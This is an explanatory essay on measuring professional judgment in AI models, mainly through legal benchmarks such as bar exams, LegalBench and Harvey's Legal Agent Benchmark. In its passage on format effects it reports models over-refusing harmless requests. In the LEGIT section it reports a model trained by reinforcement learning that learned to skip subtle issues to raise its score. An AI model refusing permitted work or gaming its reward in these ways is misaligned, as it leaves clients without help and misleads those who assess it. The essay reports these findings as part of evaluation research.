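# Measuring professional judgment in AI systems

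## What professional judgment is and why a correct answer can miss it

Professional judgment is the ability to decide well in a client's or patient's case when the question is incomplete and competent experts may disagree. Lawyers, doctors and accountants depend on it, and medical educators have spent decades working out how to test it in trainees. AI models now draft contracts, answer medical questions and carry out office work over many steps, which raises the same measurement problem. Most tests of AI on professional work compare the model's answer with a key. Models do well on these tests and pass bar exams, but testing whether a model would notice information missing from the question is harder.

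### A question about a non-compete clause

In an invented case, the owner of a small engineering firm writes to her lawyer to ask whether the non-compete clause in her chief designer's contract is enforceable. The clause bars him from working for a rival for two years after he leaves. She attaches the firm's file.

Suppose that courts in her state enforce such clauses when they protect a real business interest and are reasonable in length and area. A correct answer, one that would get full marks in an exam, would say that the clause is probably enforceable. The designer knows the firm's prices and customers, so the firm has an interest to protect. Courts there have previously accepted two-year clauses, and this one covers only the region where the firm does business.

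A good lawyer would say the same and keep reading. The file contains a supply contract with the firm's biggest customer, and the contract renews only if the firm gives notice by 31 March. It is now 12 April, and there is no notice in the file. The owner did not ask about this and may not know. A call this week might still save the contract.

The lawyer would also wonder why the client is asking now, since the designer has not resigned. An email in the file mentions a valuation of the firm, and in a short phone call she explains that she wants to sell within the year and that a buyer is worried the designer will leave and take customers with him. A bonus that keeps him through the sale may therefore be worth more to her than a lawsuit she would win. The tax she owes may also depend on how the sale contract divides the price between the business and her own promise not to compete with the buyer.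 The lawyer recognizes this issue but doesn't know enough about tax to advise on it, and so sends her to a tax specialist before she signs anything.

Everything in the exam-style answer is correct, but if the owner had acted on it alone, she could have lost her biggest customer and perhaps the sale.

Lawyers' professional rules expect much of this. According to the comments on the rule about the lawyer as adviser in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), advice in narrow legal terms may be of little value to a client when practical considerations such as cost matter most. A lawyer who knows that a client is about to do something with serious legal consequences may have to speak up unasked. A lawyer should also recommend consulting another professional, such as an accountant, when a competent lawyer would do so. A separate comment in the same rules suggests that the most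 fundamental legal skill may be identifying what kind of legal problems a situation involves.

### Three abilities, and the weighing in each

The lawyer in the example used three abilities. Issue-spotting is noticing a relevant problem in the facts without being told to look for it, as with the missed notice. Escalation is stopping to ask a person, handing over a decision, or sending someone to more urgent or specialised help, as in the referral to the tax specialist. The third ability is recognising unstated goals, such as the sale of the firm. These are things the client wants or needs but has not mentioned, which the lawyer can infer or ask about. The abilities overlap in practice, as in the phone call, which was an escalation made to confirm a goal.

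All of them involve weighing one consideration against another. A letter that lists forty possible problems makes the urgent one hard to find. Asking questions takes the client's time and money, but not asking risks a mistake. A lawyer who pursues the goal behind a request can end up overriding the request. The Missouri comments set limits here: a lawyer ordinarily has no duty to investigate a client's affairs or to give advice the client has said she does not want, and may take a technical question at face value if the client is experienced in legal matters. If the same letter had come from the legal department of a large company, the exam-style answer might have been the right one to send. The client also needs a recommendation when experts disagree, such as when the tax specialist and the firm's accountant want the price divided differently. The Missouri Supreme Court says legal advice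 "at its best" often consists of making such a recommendation.

Judgment is hard to score because more warnings, more questions and more attention to the client's wider aims each help only up to a point, and that point depends on the client.

### How tests turn work into scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The easiest scoring rule to apply is an answer key. Early medical benchmarks used multiple-choice questions in the style of licensing exams. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes these benchmarks as an early signal that captures factual recall more than usefulness in practice. Such questions also tend to concern a single moment, while a clinician's work involves many steps.

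There is no answer key for a letter to a client, so researchers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader uses to score the work, usually with a weight for each. Suppose the rubric for the non-compete letter gives three points for stating the legal test, three for applying it to the two-year term, two for applying it to the region, one for clear prose and one for mentioning the missed notice. The exam-style letter earns nine points out of ten. If the researchers make the missed notice worth five points instead, the same letter earns nine out of fourteen. In *Motivations for Reframing Large Language Model Benchmarking for Legal Applications*, a 2024 position paper, Ranjan and Ma criticized the point values in BigLaw Bench, a collection of legal tasks from the legal-AI company Harvey. The values looked arbitrary to them, with style and structure counting for much less than the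 presence or absence of individual facts.

Someone then has to apply the rubric, and experts are expensive. Practising lawyers spent roughly 242 hours grading for *JudgmentBench* (2026), a dataset of 30 legal tasks from researchers at Stanford, Snorkel AI and Harvey. The paper values those hours at about $242,000 in billable time. Costs like these push researchers towards a model grader, an AI model that scores or compares the work of AI models.

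Whoever does the grading, the scores need to be reliable, meaning that they come out about the same when someone repeats the measurement. An AI model can give different answers to the same prompt, so McKinney and colleagues advise running each case several times. Graders vary too. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent graders give the same verdict on the same work, and the raw figure can flatter them. Say that two graders each pass 90 letters out of 100 and reach the same verdict on 84. Graders who handed out passes at random, at that same rate, would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

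κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so these graders barely agree at all.

Rare events distort accuracy in a similar way, which matters for issue-spotting. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of medical notes. A model that always answers "negative" is right 95% of the time but misses every patient who has the condition. Most client files contain no missed deadline, so a model that never checked for one would be right about most of them.

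### Construct validity and what threatens it

A test can produce reliable scores and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article that educational testers still draw on, Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on a score, not of the test itself. On this view, a bar exam result can be good evidence that a model knows contract law but poor evidence that it would have found the missed notice.

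One of the two threats Messick described is construct underrepresentation, which means that the test leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure. The exam-style question about the non-compete clause has this problem when someone reads the score as a measure of legal judgment, because the question supplies the issue and the candidate never has to find it.

Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the quality being measured. It can lower scores, as when a history test requires so much reading that poor readers seem not to know any history. It can also raise them, through clues in the format or material that some candidates have seen before. AI models face this second problem on a large scale, because a published benchmark may end up in the next model's training data. Using models as graders adds another source of variance. *JudgmentBench* cites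 research in which model graders' scores shifted with the length of an answer and the order in which they received two answers, so a padded letter may beat a better short one.

Messick acknowledged that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas looks like contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that mathematics teachers want to develop. Similarly, clear prose in the lawyer's letter matters a lot for advising a worried owner, even though it has little to do with knowing the law. Messick also warned that realistic simulations are especially prone to contamination by irrelevant factors, because people use contextual clues to navigate a complex setting. The warning applies to any test with a client file. If one of the six documents in the file is a supply contract that nobody has mentioned, a candidate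 can guess where the problem lies.

Some evidence now shows how much format matters when testing AI. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks with the same declared subject ranked the models in the same order. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they estimated that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified format only by whether a model graded the test, the effect of format grew to 0.526 and the effect of subject disappeared. On BBQ, a widely reported benchmark of social bias, the ranking of models by accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A typical BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and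 asks who is strong. The correct reply is that nobody can tell, and a model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or may just reason badly.

These results come from short, single-exchange tasks with automatic scoring, so they do not apply directly to a long piece of legal or medical work. Part of the format effect may also reflect real differences in ability, since writing an answer takes skills that picking one does not. Still, the results are a reason to be suspicious when two tests of "judgment" agree and both use a model grader.

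Desai and colleagues also found that models which scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of over-refusal, where the error is refusing a harmless request. Researchers had built the over-refusal tests because the refusal tests could not detect excessive caution. A test of escalation that gives credit only for stopping to ask has the same flaw, because a model could get top marks by asking every time.

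### How often benchmarks make the case for themselves

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of these problems in language-model benchmarks. It started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. After keyword filtering and AI screening, 29 expert reviewers coded the 445 papers that introduced a benchmark of what models can do.

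Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of disputed concepts such as "harmlessness". Professional judgment is surely another. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. To score answers, 81.3% used exact matching to a correct answer, and 40.7% used no other method, while 17.1% used model graders and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, and 32.4% compared the models with people. Just 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its subject.

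The percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a chance-corrected scale like kappa, and most papers had a single main reviewer. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release on their own or that appear in specialist journals, and these include many of the legal and medical tests. But the broad finding, that researchers mostly score by matching answers and often don't argue that doing so is valid, would hold even with a fair amount of coding error. Matching is a reasonable way to test knowledge of contract law, but in the case of the owner's letter it would miss nearly everything that set the good lawyer apart.

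### Miller's pyramid

Medical educators had encountered the gap between exams and practice much earlier. *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (Miller, 1990) arranged the assessment of doctors as a pyramid with four levels. According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), Miller held that no single method could capture the complexity of medical practice. Each level needs its own methods. The table shows the levels alongside the non-compete case.

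| Level | What it covers | Usual way of testing doctors | The lawyer's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Knowledge | Written exams, often multiple-choice | Recalls when courts enforce a non-compete clause |
| Knows how | Competence | Written exams with case problems | Applies the law to the designer's contract |
| Shows how | Performance in a test | OSCE | Advises an actor who plays the owner and brings a file |
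| Does | Action in ordinary practice | Patient records, ratings by colleagues, observation at work | Advises real owners on an ordinary working day |

An OSCE, or objective structured clinical examination, is a series of timed consultations with trained patient actors, which examiners score. In *MedQA-CS*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the pyramid to classify AI tests. They argued that multiple-choice benchmarks reach only "knows" and "knows how", so they built an imitation OSCE from 44 cases to reach "shows how". Models that matched or beat experts on multiple-choice questions scored much lower on this test. The gap is suggestive, but the two kinds of score are not on the same scale, and the models are now two years old. The new test also still relied partly on an answer key. When a model asked the patient a question, the grader gave credit if it matched one in a prepared bank and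 did not repeat an earlier question, so a shrewd question missing from the bank would earn nothing.

Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, called it a "sensible but still unproved assumption" that watching doctors at work, the top of the pyramid, reflects their routine performance much better than testing them does. Patients' outcomes, which the public cares about most, are hard to use for grading one doctor. Teams and systems affect them too, some patients are sicker than others with the same condition, doctors see different mixes of cases, and a sound estimate needs a large number of patients. Judging an AI model by what happens to its users raises all of the same difficulties.

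### Scoring without an agreed right answer

Making a test realistic does not give it a correct answer to score against. Ranjan and Ma, drawing on an earlier study of lawyers' annotations, write that even senior attorneys rarely reach the same conclusions about a legal problem, and they count this variety among the profession's strengths. In the missed notice example, one good lawyer would have the owner call her customer the same day. Another would first find out whether someone at the firm had given notice by email, since the call would tell the customer that it was free to leave. A test author who puts only one of these courses in the answer key will mark a competent lawyer wrong for choosing the other.

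*JudgmentBench* states that without a standard independent of the grading methods, "each methodology is itself a definition of quality". A rubric defines good work as work that satisfies the listed criteria. A pairwise comparison, in which a grader sees two pieces of work and says which is better, defines it as work that graders prefer. If the two methods disagree about a letter, there is no independent measure of its quality to settle the disagreement.

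*JudgmentBench* reviews three indirect ways around this problem. Researchers can check whether graders agree, but graders may agree because they all respond to the same surface features, such as polish. Researchers can also compare scores with outcomes, but the facts and the law affect outcomes too, so a strong brief may lose and a weak one may win. Or they can produce work of deliberately different quality and see which scoring method recovers the intended order. *JudgmentBench* uses this third method, with three versions of each task written by an AI model under different instructions. The intended order therefore rests on those instructions and on the opinion of one lawyer, with more than 30 years of practice, that the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' real work.

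## Bar exams and legal question sets

The best-known legal tests for AI are exams for human lawyers, especially the US bar exam. Most US states use the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which comes from the non-profit National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). The traditional version takes twelve hours over two days and combines multiple-choice questions, essays and a performance test.

A multiple-choice question describes a short scenario, asks a question about it and offers four possible answers. The candidate has to know the law and apply it, but the options show which issues are relevant. An essay question has no options, so the candidate has to work out from the facts which rules matter before applying them. This tests issue-spotting, but an easier kind than a lawyer faces, because examiners include nearly every fact for a reason and the candidate knows it.

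The performance test comes closest to ordinary legal work. The candidate gets a file of documents, the relevant law and an assignment such as a memo or a letter to a client. According to The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Performance Test (MPT)*, candidates have to separate relevant from irrelevant facts. The first of the six skills in NCBE's *MPT Skills Tested* (2023) is problem solving, which starts with identifying and diagnosing the problem. But the test has only two 90-minute tasks, which count for 20% of the total score according to NCBE's *About the MPT*, so a candidate can do badly on it and still pass.

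### Client counselling in the NextGen exam

In July 2026 ten jurisdictions introduced a new version of the Uniform Bar Examination, the NextGen UBE, which will replace the old one by July 2028. According to NCBE's *Official Examinees’ Guide to the NextGen UBE* (2025), 49% of the score comes from standalone multiple-choice questions, 30% from performance tasks and 21% from sets of linked questions about a shared scenario. Some of these sets cover client counselling. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Content Scope* (2025) lists 28 tasks that the exam may include. Several resemble what the lawyer did in the non-compete case: working out how to identify a client's needs, finding gaps in the information and deciding which facts to investigate.

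One set in NCBE's *Sample NextGen UBE Integrated Question Sets* concerns a tenant whose apartment has flooded. According to the lawyer's notes, she wants to renew her lease and cannot afford to move. The landlord then offers her another apartment in the same complex on a month-to-month lease. The candidate has to list two drawbacks of the offer in light of the client's "known objectives, interests, and constraints". Accepted answers include losing the protection of a one-year lease and having to pay for the move. This tests whether advice suits the client, but the candidate doesn't have to discover her goals because they are already in the notes.

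The same set shows how an exam can identify the legal issue for the candidate. The notes mention in passing that the tenant makes out her rent checks to the property manager by name, although the landlord is a company. A sharp lawyer might wonder why. But the question states that the manager may be personally liable for the company's debts and asks for two facts that support this, and the check is one of the accepted answers.

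### GPT-4's result in 2023 and where models stand now

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The result became a standard example of AI reaching professional level. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* that it depended heavily on the multiple-choice part. Eric Martínez later re-analysed the percentile and objected that it came from February sittings, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it. More conservative conversions, which compared the same answers with different test takers, put GPT-4 closer to the 40th to 60th percentile, according to the summary by Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*.

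In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models reached the threshold for Taiwan's bar exam, and GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, scored near the average of successful candidates. No model reached the threshold for the exam that selects judges and prosecutors. AI models graded the answers, and the test left out the Chinese essay that human candidates have to write.

In a Thai mock bar exam in early 2026, Akarajaradwong and colleagues had eight models and 42 law students answer the same three essay questions. Human examiners marked the answers without knowing that any came from AI. The models averaged 13.1 out of 30, within the range of the students' scores but below the usual pass mark of 15. Some models that would do well on multiple choice therefore still seem to do poorly on written exams, though the models tested were several generations behind the best systems of late 2026.

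### When the question names the issue

Guha and colleagues released LegalBench, a widely used collection of legal questions for AI, in 2023. Its 162 tasks cover six types of reasoning: spotting issues, recalling rules, applying them, reaching the conclusion they require, interpreting legal text and understanding how legal arguments work. In most of the issue-spotting tasks, the model reads a post from someone who wants legal help and answers yes or no to whether it raises a particular kind of issue, such as housing or employment. *Pub-LawBench* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes issue-spotting in LegalBench as classifying a problem by legal domain and issue type.

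Classification makes scoring easy, but it removes the hard part of the task, which is thinking of the question. The lawyer in the engineering firm's case had to think to ask, "Has the client missed a renewal deadline?" When the question is supplied, finding the answer in the firm's file only takes careful reading.

A model can answer yes-or-no questions accurately and still be poor at spotting issues. Suppose a model answers such questions correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the issue is present. A lawyer uses it to check a file for 200 possible issues, two of which are present. The model will probably find both, but it will also report about 20 that don't exist (10% of 198). A benchmark that asks one question at a time would show the 90% accuracy but not how many of the reported issues are false.

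Scores on LegalBench are now close together. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model from the information company Thomson Reuters, gives scores between 76.8% and 84.3% for ten large models. Of the five small models tested, Gemma 4 31B scored highest on LegalBench (83.1%) but lowest (34.2%) on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which involves longer work with case files. The top large model on LegalBench also came last on Harvey's test. Skill with software tools, rather than legal judgment, may explain some of this, but a good LegalBench score is a poor guide to how a model will handle a case file.

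### Longer exam answers

Law-school exams include questions without a list of options. LEXam, a 2025 benchmark, contains 7,537 questions from 340 Swiss law exams, and 2,841 of those questions are open. The model being tested writes an answer, and model graders compare it with a reference answer and the reasoning the examiner expected. This grading can expose a correct conclusion that rests on bad reasoning. However, the reference answers average only 247 words, and each open question is typically one part of a problem that the examiner has already divided up.

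*GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) gave 32 models 81 practice cases for the German state exam in public law and asked for a complete legal opinion on each. The facts of a case cite about four legal provisions on average, while the reference solution cites 52, so the model has to find most of the relevant law itself. Scores ranged from 4.8 to 76.4 out of 100.

Even these essay scores may reflect knowledge more than judgment. Zubaer and colleagues also asked the models to recite legal provisions from memory, and the recitation scores correlated at 0.92 with the essay scores. A test of legal reasoning gives little separate information about reasoning if it ranks models almost exactly as a recitation test does, although the correlation may exist just because stronger models are better at both tasks.

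The researchers then gave seven of the models the provisions that the reference solutions cite. Although these provisions come close to listing the issues, scores rose by only 2 to 6 points. Lack of access to the right law was apparently not the main obstacle for these models.

### Polish rulings and Indian court papers

Two studies from 2025 compared multiple-choice and written exams more directly. Karp and colleagues gave three models the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Human candidates need at least five years of relevant experience. The models were tested after the human candidates, under the same time limits. The researchers did not correct the models' answers, and the official committee marked them. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o, to mark the written rulings against the committee's criteria and the correct legal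 analysis.

| Model | Past knowledge questions | 2025 knowledge test | Ruling: committee's mark | Ruling: GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.4% | 74% | 37/100 | 88/100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 85.1% | 40% | 30/100 | 90/100 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 77.4% | 70% | 8/100 | 85/100 |

The knowledge scores are for models that could search statutes and earlier rulings. GPT-4.1 scored 88.4% on questions the researchers had used to tune the search system, but 74% on the new test. Claude scored 40% mostly because of technical limits, since it answered only 30 of the 50 questions in time.

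All three models failed the written part, which required 50 points to pass. The committee gave each model zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions. Claude reached a largely correct decision through badly flawed reasoning. GPT-4.1 failed at issue-spotting when it "invented a problem not present in the case" and filled its ruling with unrelated case law. Even the committee thought the rulings looked professional at first glance.

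Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, found a similar but smaller gap in India. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average of past top scorers on all four multiple-choice exams. They also tested the models on three written papers from the exam for lawyers who want to file cases in the Supreme Court. Five lawyers with this qualification compared the models' answers with those of the top human candidate, without being told which were which. All five gave the human a higher total than Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 9 to 50 marks, and the two other models did worse. On the ethics paper, however, three of the five preferred Gemini.

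The examiners criticized the models' judgment as much as their knowledge. They found long restatements of basic principles, speculation about side issues and disclaimers that added nothing, all of which they called "slop". Human candidates learn to use their limited time and space on the most important points, which the models' answers often obscured.

The comparison was hard for the models because the human was the exam's best candidate. The blinding was probably imperfect, since some answers opened with phrases like "In my capacity as a legal AI". The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's models would do. They are better evidence that strong multiple-choice scores and weak written work can occur together.

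### Model graders and human examiners

In Poland, GPT-4o marked more generously than the committee and found smaller differences between the models. It gave all three rulings 28 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, where the committee had given zero. Its marks put the models within five points of each other, while the committee's marks were 29 points apart. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o would have concluded that all three models passed easily and that Bielik was about as good as the others. This test used one older grader and three papers, so the size of the error may not be typical. Zubaer and colleagues cite a German benchmark in which a model's grades correlated at 0.76 with those of human markers.

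In the Thai study, a larger panel of 26 models marked the same 15 answers as three trained examiners. The models and examiners mostly agreed where the official marking rules were clear, but the rules did not say how to mark a correct conclusion that failed to cite the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Twenty-two models matched or came close to the more generous examiners, and none consistently marked like the strict one. Close agreement among model graders can therefore hide a dispute between experts about what good work is.

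Human marks are also an imperfect standard. In the Indian study, one examiner gave a human-written script on practice and procedure 69 marks, and another gave it 98.

### What exam scores are good for

Exams have practical advantages over most other tests of professional work. Juvekar and colleagues spent less than $500 running all their models, while grading in *JudgmentBench* took roughly $242,000 worth of lawyers' time. Anyone with the questions and the answer key can repeat a multiple-choice test on a new model the same day. Exams also come with human norms, such as pass marks and past candidates' scores, which most AI benchmarks lack. Judgment also depends on knowledge. A lawyer who doesn't know that the way a sale price is split affects tax won't think to send the client to a tax specialist. A low score on a fair exam is therefore good evidence that a model isn't ready to advise anyone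 unsupervised.

A high score is harder to interpret. A pass mark works for people partly because those who pass have usually also studied for years and had some experience of dealing with others. Someone who knows enough contract law to pass can usually also tell when a client is confused. Nobody has shown that knowledge and judgment go together in the same way in AI models, and the written rulings in Poland are a reason for caution.

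Exams also leave out much of what the lawyer did for the engineering firm. The examiner chooses the facts, removes most of the irrelevant detail and decides when the question is complete. A candidate may earn marks for naming a fact to investigate, but can't call the client and find out that she wants to sell. Sometimes the format even rewards assuming a fact rather than checking it. The Polish exam cases did not always state whether a representative had attached a power of attorney, so Karp and colleagues designed their system to assume that any formal requirement the case didn't mention had been met. That was sensible for an exam, but a judge with a real appeal would have to check.

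## Legal case files with issues planted in them

Case-file tests include some of the irrelevant material found in real legal work, whereas nearly every fact in a short exam question matters. The builders assemble a client's documents, hide legal problems in them and add papers that have little to do with those problems. The model gets the file and a short instruction, and has to produce a memo, a marked-up contract or some other piece of work. A grader then uses a rubric to check whether the model found each hidden issue, explained it correctly and rated how serious it is. Because the builders know what they hid, they can score issue-spotting without first agreeing on what a perfect report would look like.

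The main example is Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which the company released in May 2026 with more than 1,200 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice and over 75,000 criteria. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* that Harvey started from real matters that practising lawyers had handled and split them into the jobs a partner would give an associate. The instructions average 50 words, and the model has only the documents in the file to work from.

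### The Crestview acquisition

In one LAB task, a fictional buyer is about to pay $458 million for Crestview Software Solutions. Some of Crestview's contracts contain change-of-control clauses, which give the other party rights if Crestview gets a new owner. A customer might be able to cancel its contract. The buyer's lawyers need to know about these clauses before the deal closes.

The file includes eight important contracts along with documents that may or may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. The model has to find the clauses, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

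The rubric has 57 criteria for nine planted issues, with four to nine criteria per issue. They cover the underlying facts, the severity rating, the money at stake and the recommended action. Some only require careful reading of one document, such as noticing that an exclusive licence becomes non-exclusive after a change of control. Others require information from across the file, because the memo has to add up the total financial exposure, put all the necessary consents on one timeline and reconcile contracts that define "change of control" differently.

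A grader marks every criterion pass or fail. The criterion pass rate is the average share of criteria that a model's work satisfies. Harvey's headline score is the much stricter all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the work satisfies every criterion. Grupen and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a report that finds eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, since either of the missing two could change the economics of the deal.

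### How 94% becomes 12%

The two scores can be far apart. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, satisfied 94.1% of the criteria but had an all-pass rate of 11.7% in Harvey's own evaluation on its private tasks.

Most of the difference is simple arithmetic. If a model has a 94% chance of satisfying each criterion, and the criteria are independent, its chance of satisfying all 57 is

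0.94⁵⁷ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. The real figure is roughly four times as high. Part of the reason is that rubrics vary in length. The ones Anthropic used in its own tests had between 23 and 194 criteria, and at 94% a model would get through the shortest about 24% of the time. The rest must come from clustering, meaning that some reports collect many failures and leave others with none. Some tasks are harder than others, and a model that misses an issue completely will fail all the criteria attached to it.

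But the failures cluster less than they would if the model were simply missing issues. If it handled 94% of issues perfectly and missed the rest altogether, its chance of a perfect report on nine issues would be 0.94⁹, or about 57%. The actual 12% is much closer to the figure for independent failures. Also, 6% of 57 criteria is only three or four failures per report, and missing a single issue would usually fail more criteria than that. In the typical failed report, the model probably found all the issues but got some details wrong.

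This weakens Harvey's argument for its headline score. The argument about the eight risks is a good reason to require every issue, but the rubrics also contain criteria for things like formatting. A wrong deadline can be as damaging as a missed clause, but the all-pass rate gives the same zero to a report with one wrong severity rating and a report that overlooked half the contracts. The share of planted issues that a model found would measure issue-spotting better than either score.

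### Small disagreements between graders

The all-pass rate is also very sensitive to grading errors. Suppose two model graders mark reports on 120 tasks with 57 criteria each, and disagree on only 12 of the 6,840 verdicts. Each disagreement is about a different report, which both graders pass on every other criterion. If the same grader is stricter every time, the two agree on 99.8% of the criteria, but their all-pass rates differ by ten percentage points.

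Real graders disagree with people more often than that. For *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday office tasks, human annotators rechecked a sample of a model grader's verdicts and overturned 12 of 198 passes (6%) and 16 of 80 fails (20%). If LAB's graders made mistakes at the same rates, a report with 57 passes would contain about three that a person would have failed, and a fifth of the fails on other reports would be wrong. The two kinds of error partly cancel out in a criterion pass rate, but in an all-pass rate, one wrong fail is enough to make a perfect report count as a failure. Legal criteria may be easier or harder to grade than office tasks, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

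Anthropic ran its own evaluation of Claude Opus 5 on 1,235 of the public tasks, with an older Claude model as the only grader. The criterion pass rate was 93.74%, slightly lower than in Harvey's evaluation, but the all-pass rate was 23.58%, about twice as high. The tasks and grading differed, and the model's tools probably did too, so we can't tell which caused the difference. All-pass rates from different runs therefore can't be compared directly.

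Errors in the rubrics have a similar effect. Vals AI, an outside company that ran the benchmark, reports in *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) that Harvey recently removed 17 criteria from its 120 private tasks because no model could have satisfied them. If each had been in a different task, 14% of the tasks would have been impossible to pass under accurate grading, but the criterion pass rate would have barely changed.

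### Scores in late 2026

The best scores have risen quickly. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that in May 2026 no model completed more than 7.1% of the private tasks. By 19 November the best all-pass rate in Vals AI's run was 27.1%. The benchmark has since grown to 1,749 public tasks, and Mercor's leaderboard for it, *Harvey LAB*, gives a similar top score of 27.4%. The testing company Artificial Analysis has published two sets of results, first in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) and then in *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which used different graders and a new rule about false statements.

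| Run | Best model | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate | Model graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 7.1% | Several, averaged |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% | One |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | Two, averaged |
| Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% | Three, averaged; no credit for a report with a serious false statement |

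Changes in the tasks, tools and graders may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it, because the increase is so large. The order of the top models is less certain. In Vals AI's run, first and second place were 2.1 percentage points apart, or about two and a half of the 120 tasks.

No lawyers did the same tasks in these runs, so the results don't show how often a good associate would satisfy all 57 criteria. Missing one detail out of 57 doesn't seem rare, and in a law firm a partner would read the draft and send it back.

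Grupen and colleagues also found that models that checked a draft and then changed it had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, while those that never went back to the draft had rates 1.2 points lower. These differences are large when the best score is 7.1%, but they are only correlations, and better models may be more likely to revise.

### Issues taken from court rulings

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) relies on court rulings, rather than the builders of a case file, to determine which issues count. Its dataset, LEGIT, draws on 24,406 rulings by Korean district courts in civil and administrative cases, of which the researchers set aside 300 for testing. An AI model turned each ruling into a tree of issues, and the researchers checked and corrected the test cases by hand.

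In one ruling, on a life insurance claim, the plaintiff's demand that the insurer pay is at the top of the tree. Whether the insurer must pay depends on whether the policy covered the death, which depends on whether the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Each question is an issue with its own place in the tree, along with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. The model being tested receives the facts and the demand, and has to predict the court's order and explain it.

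The scoring separates coverage, whether the model raised an issue, from correctness, whether it reached the court's conclusion on that issue. Predicting the right final order earns five of the ten points. The other five are divided among the issues below the top of the tree, two for coverage and three for correctness. If there are four issues, a model earns 0.5 points for each one it raises and another 0.75 for each one it gets right. A model that raises all four, gets two right and predicts the wrong order scores 3.5. One that raises only two, gets both right and predicts the right order scores 7.5.

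The best of 12 models, GPT-4.1, averaged 5.71. That result is now old, but what the researchers learned about training is still relevant. They tried two ways of improving Gemma 3 4B, a small model. One was retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant statutes and earlier cases and adds them to the question. This raised the total by about 0.4 points, with gains in coverage, correctness and the final order. Zubaer and colleagues found a similarly modest gain when they gave models the relevant German provisions.

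With reinforcement learning, the model practised on LEGIT cases and received its score as a reward. Its total score improved and its conclusions and final orders became more accurate, but it raised fewer of the issues. Lee and colleagues had found that a wrong conclusion on a sub-issue harmed the reasoning above it more than omitting the sub-issue did, so the model had probably learned to stick to straightforward issues and avoid subtle ones.

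This was one small model, and larger ones may respond differently. The grading looks fairly solid. Two groups of Korean lawyers who marked 44 answers had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.87. Agreement between the lawyers and the strongest model graders ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. These model graders tended to be too lenient, giving credit when an answer mentioned a similar but different legal concept.

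LEGIT has its own gaps as a test of issue-spotting. The description of the facts comes from the ruling, so a judge has already decided which facts are worth mentioning. And if neither side's lawyers nor the judge thought of an issue, it isn't in the tree.

### False alarms and poor ranking

Harvey's criteria, as Grupen and colleagues describe them, are mostly things that a report must contain. A report that raised the nine planted issues among fifty trivial ones could therefore satisfy them all, even though a client would struggle to use it.

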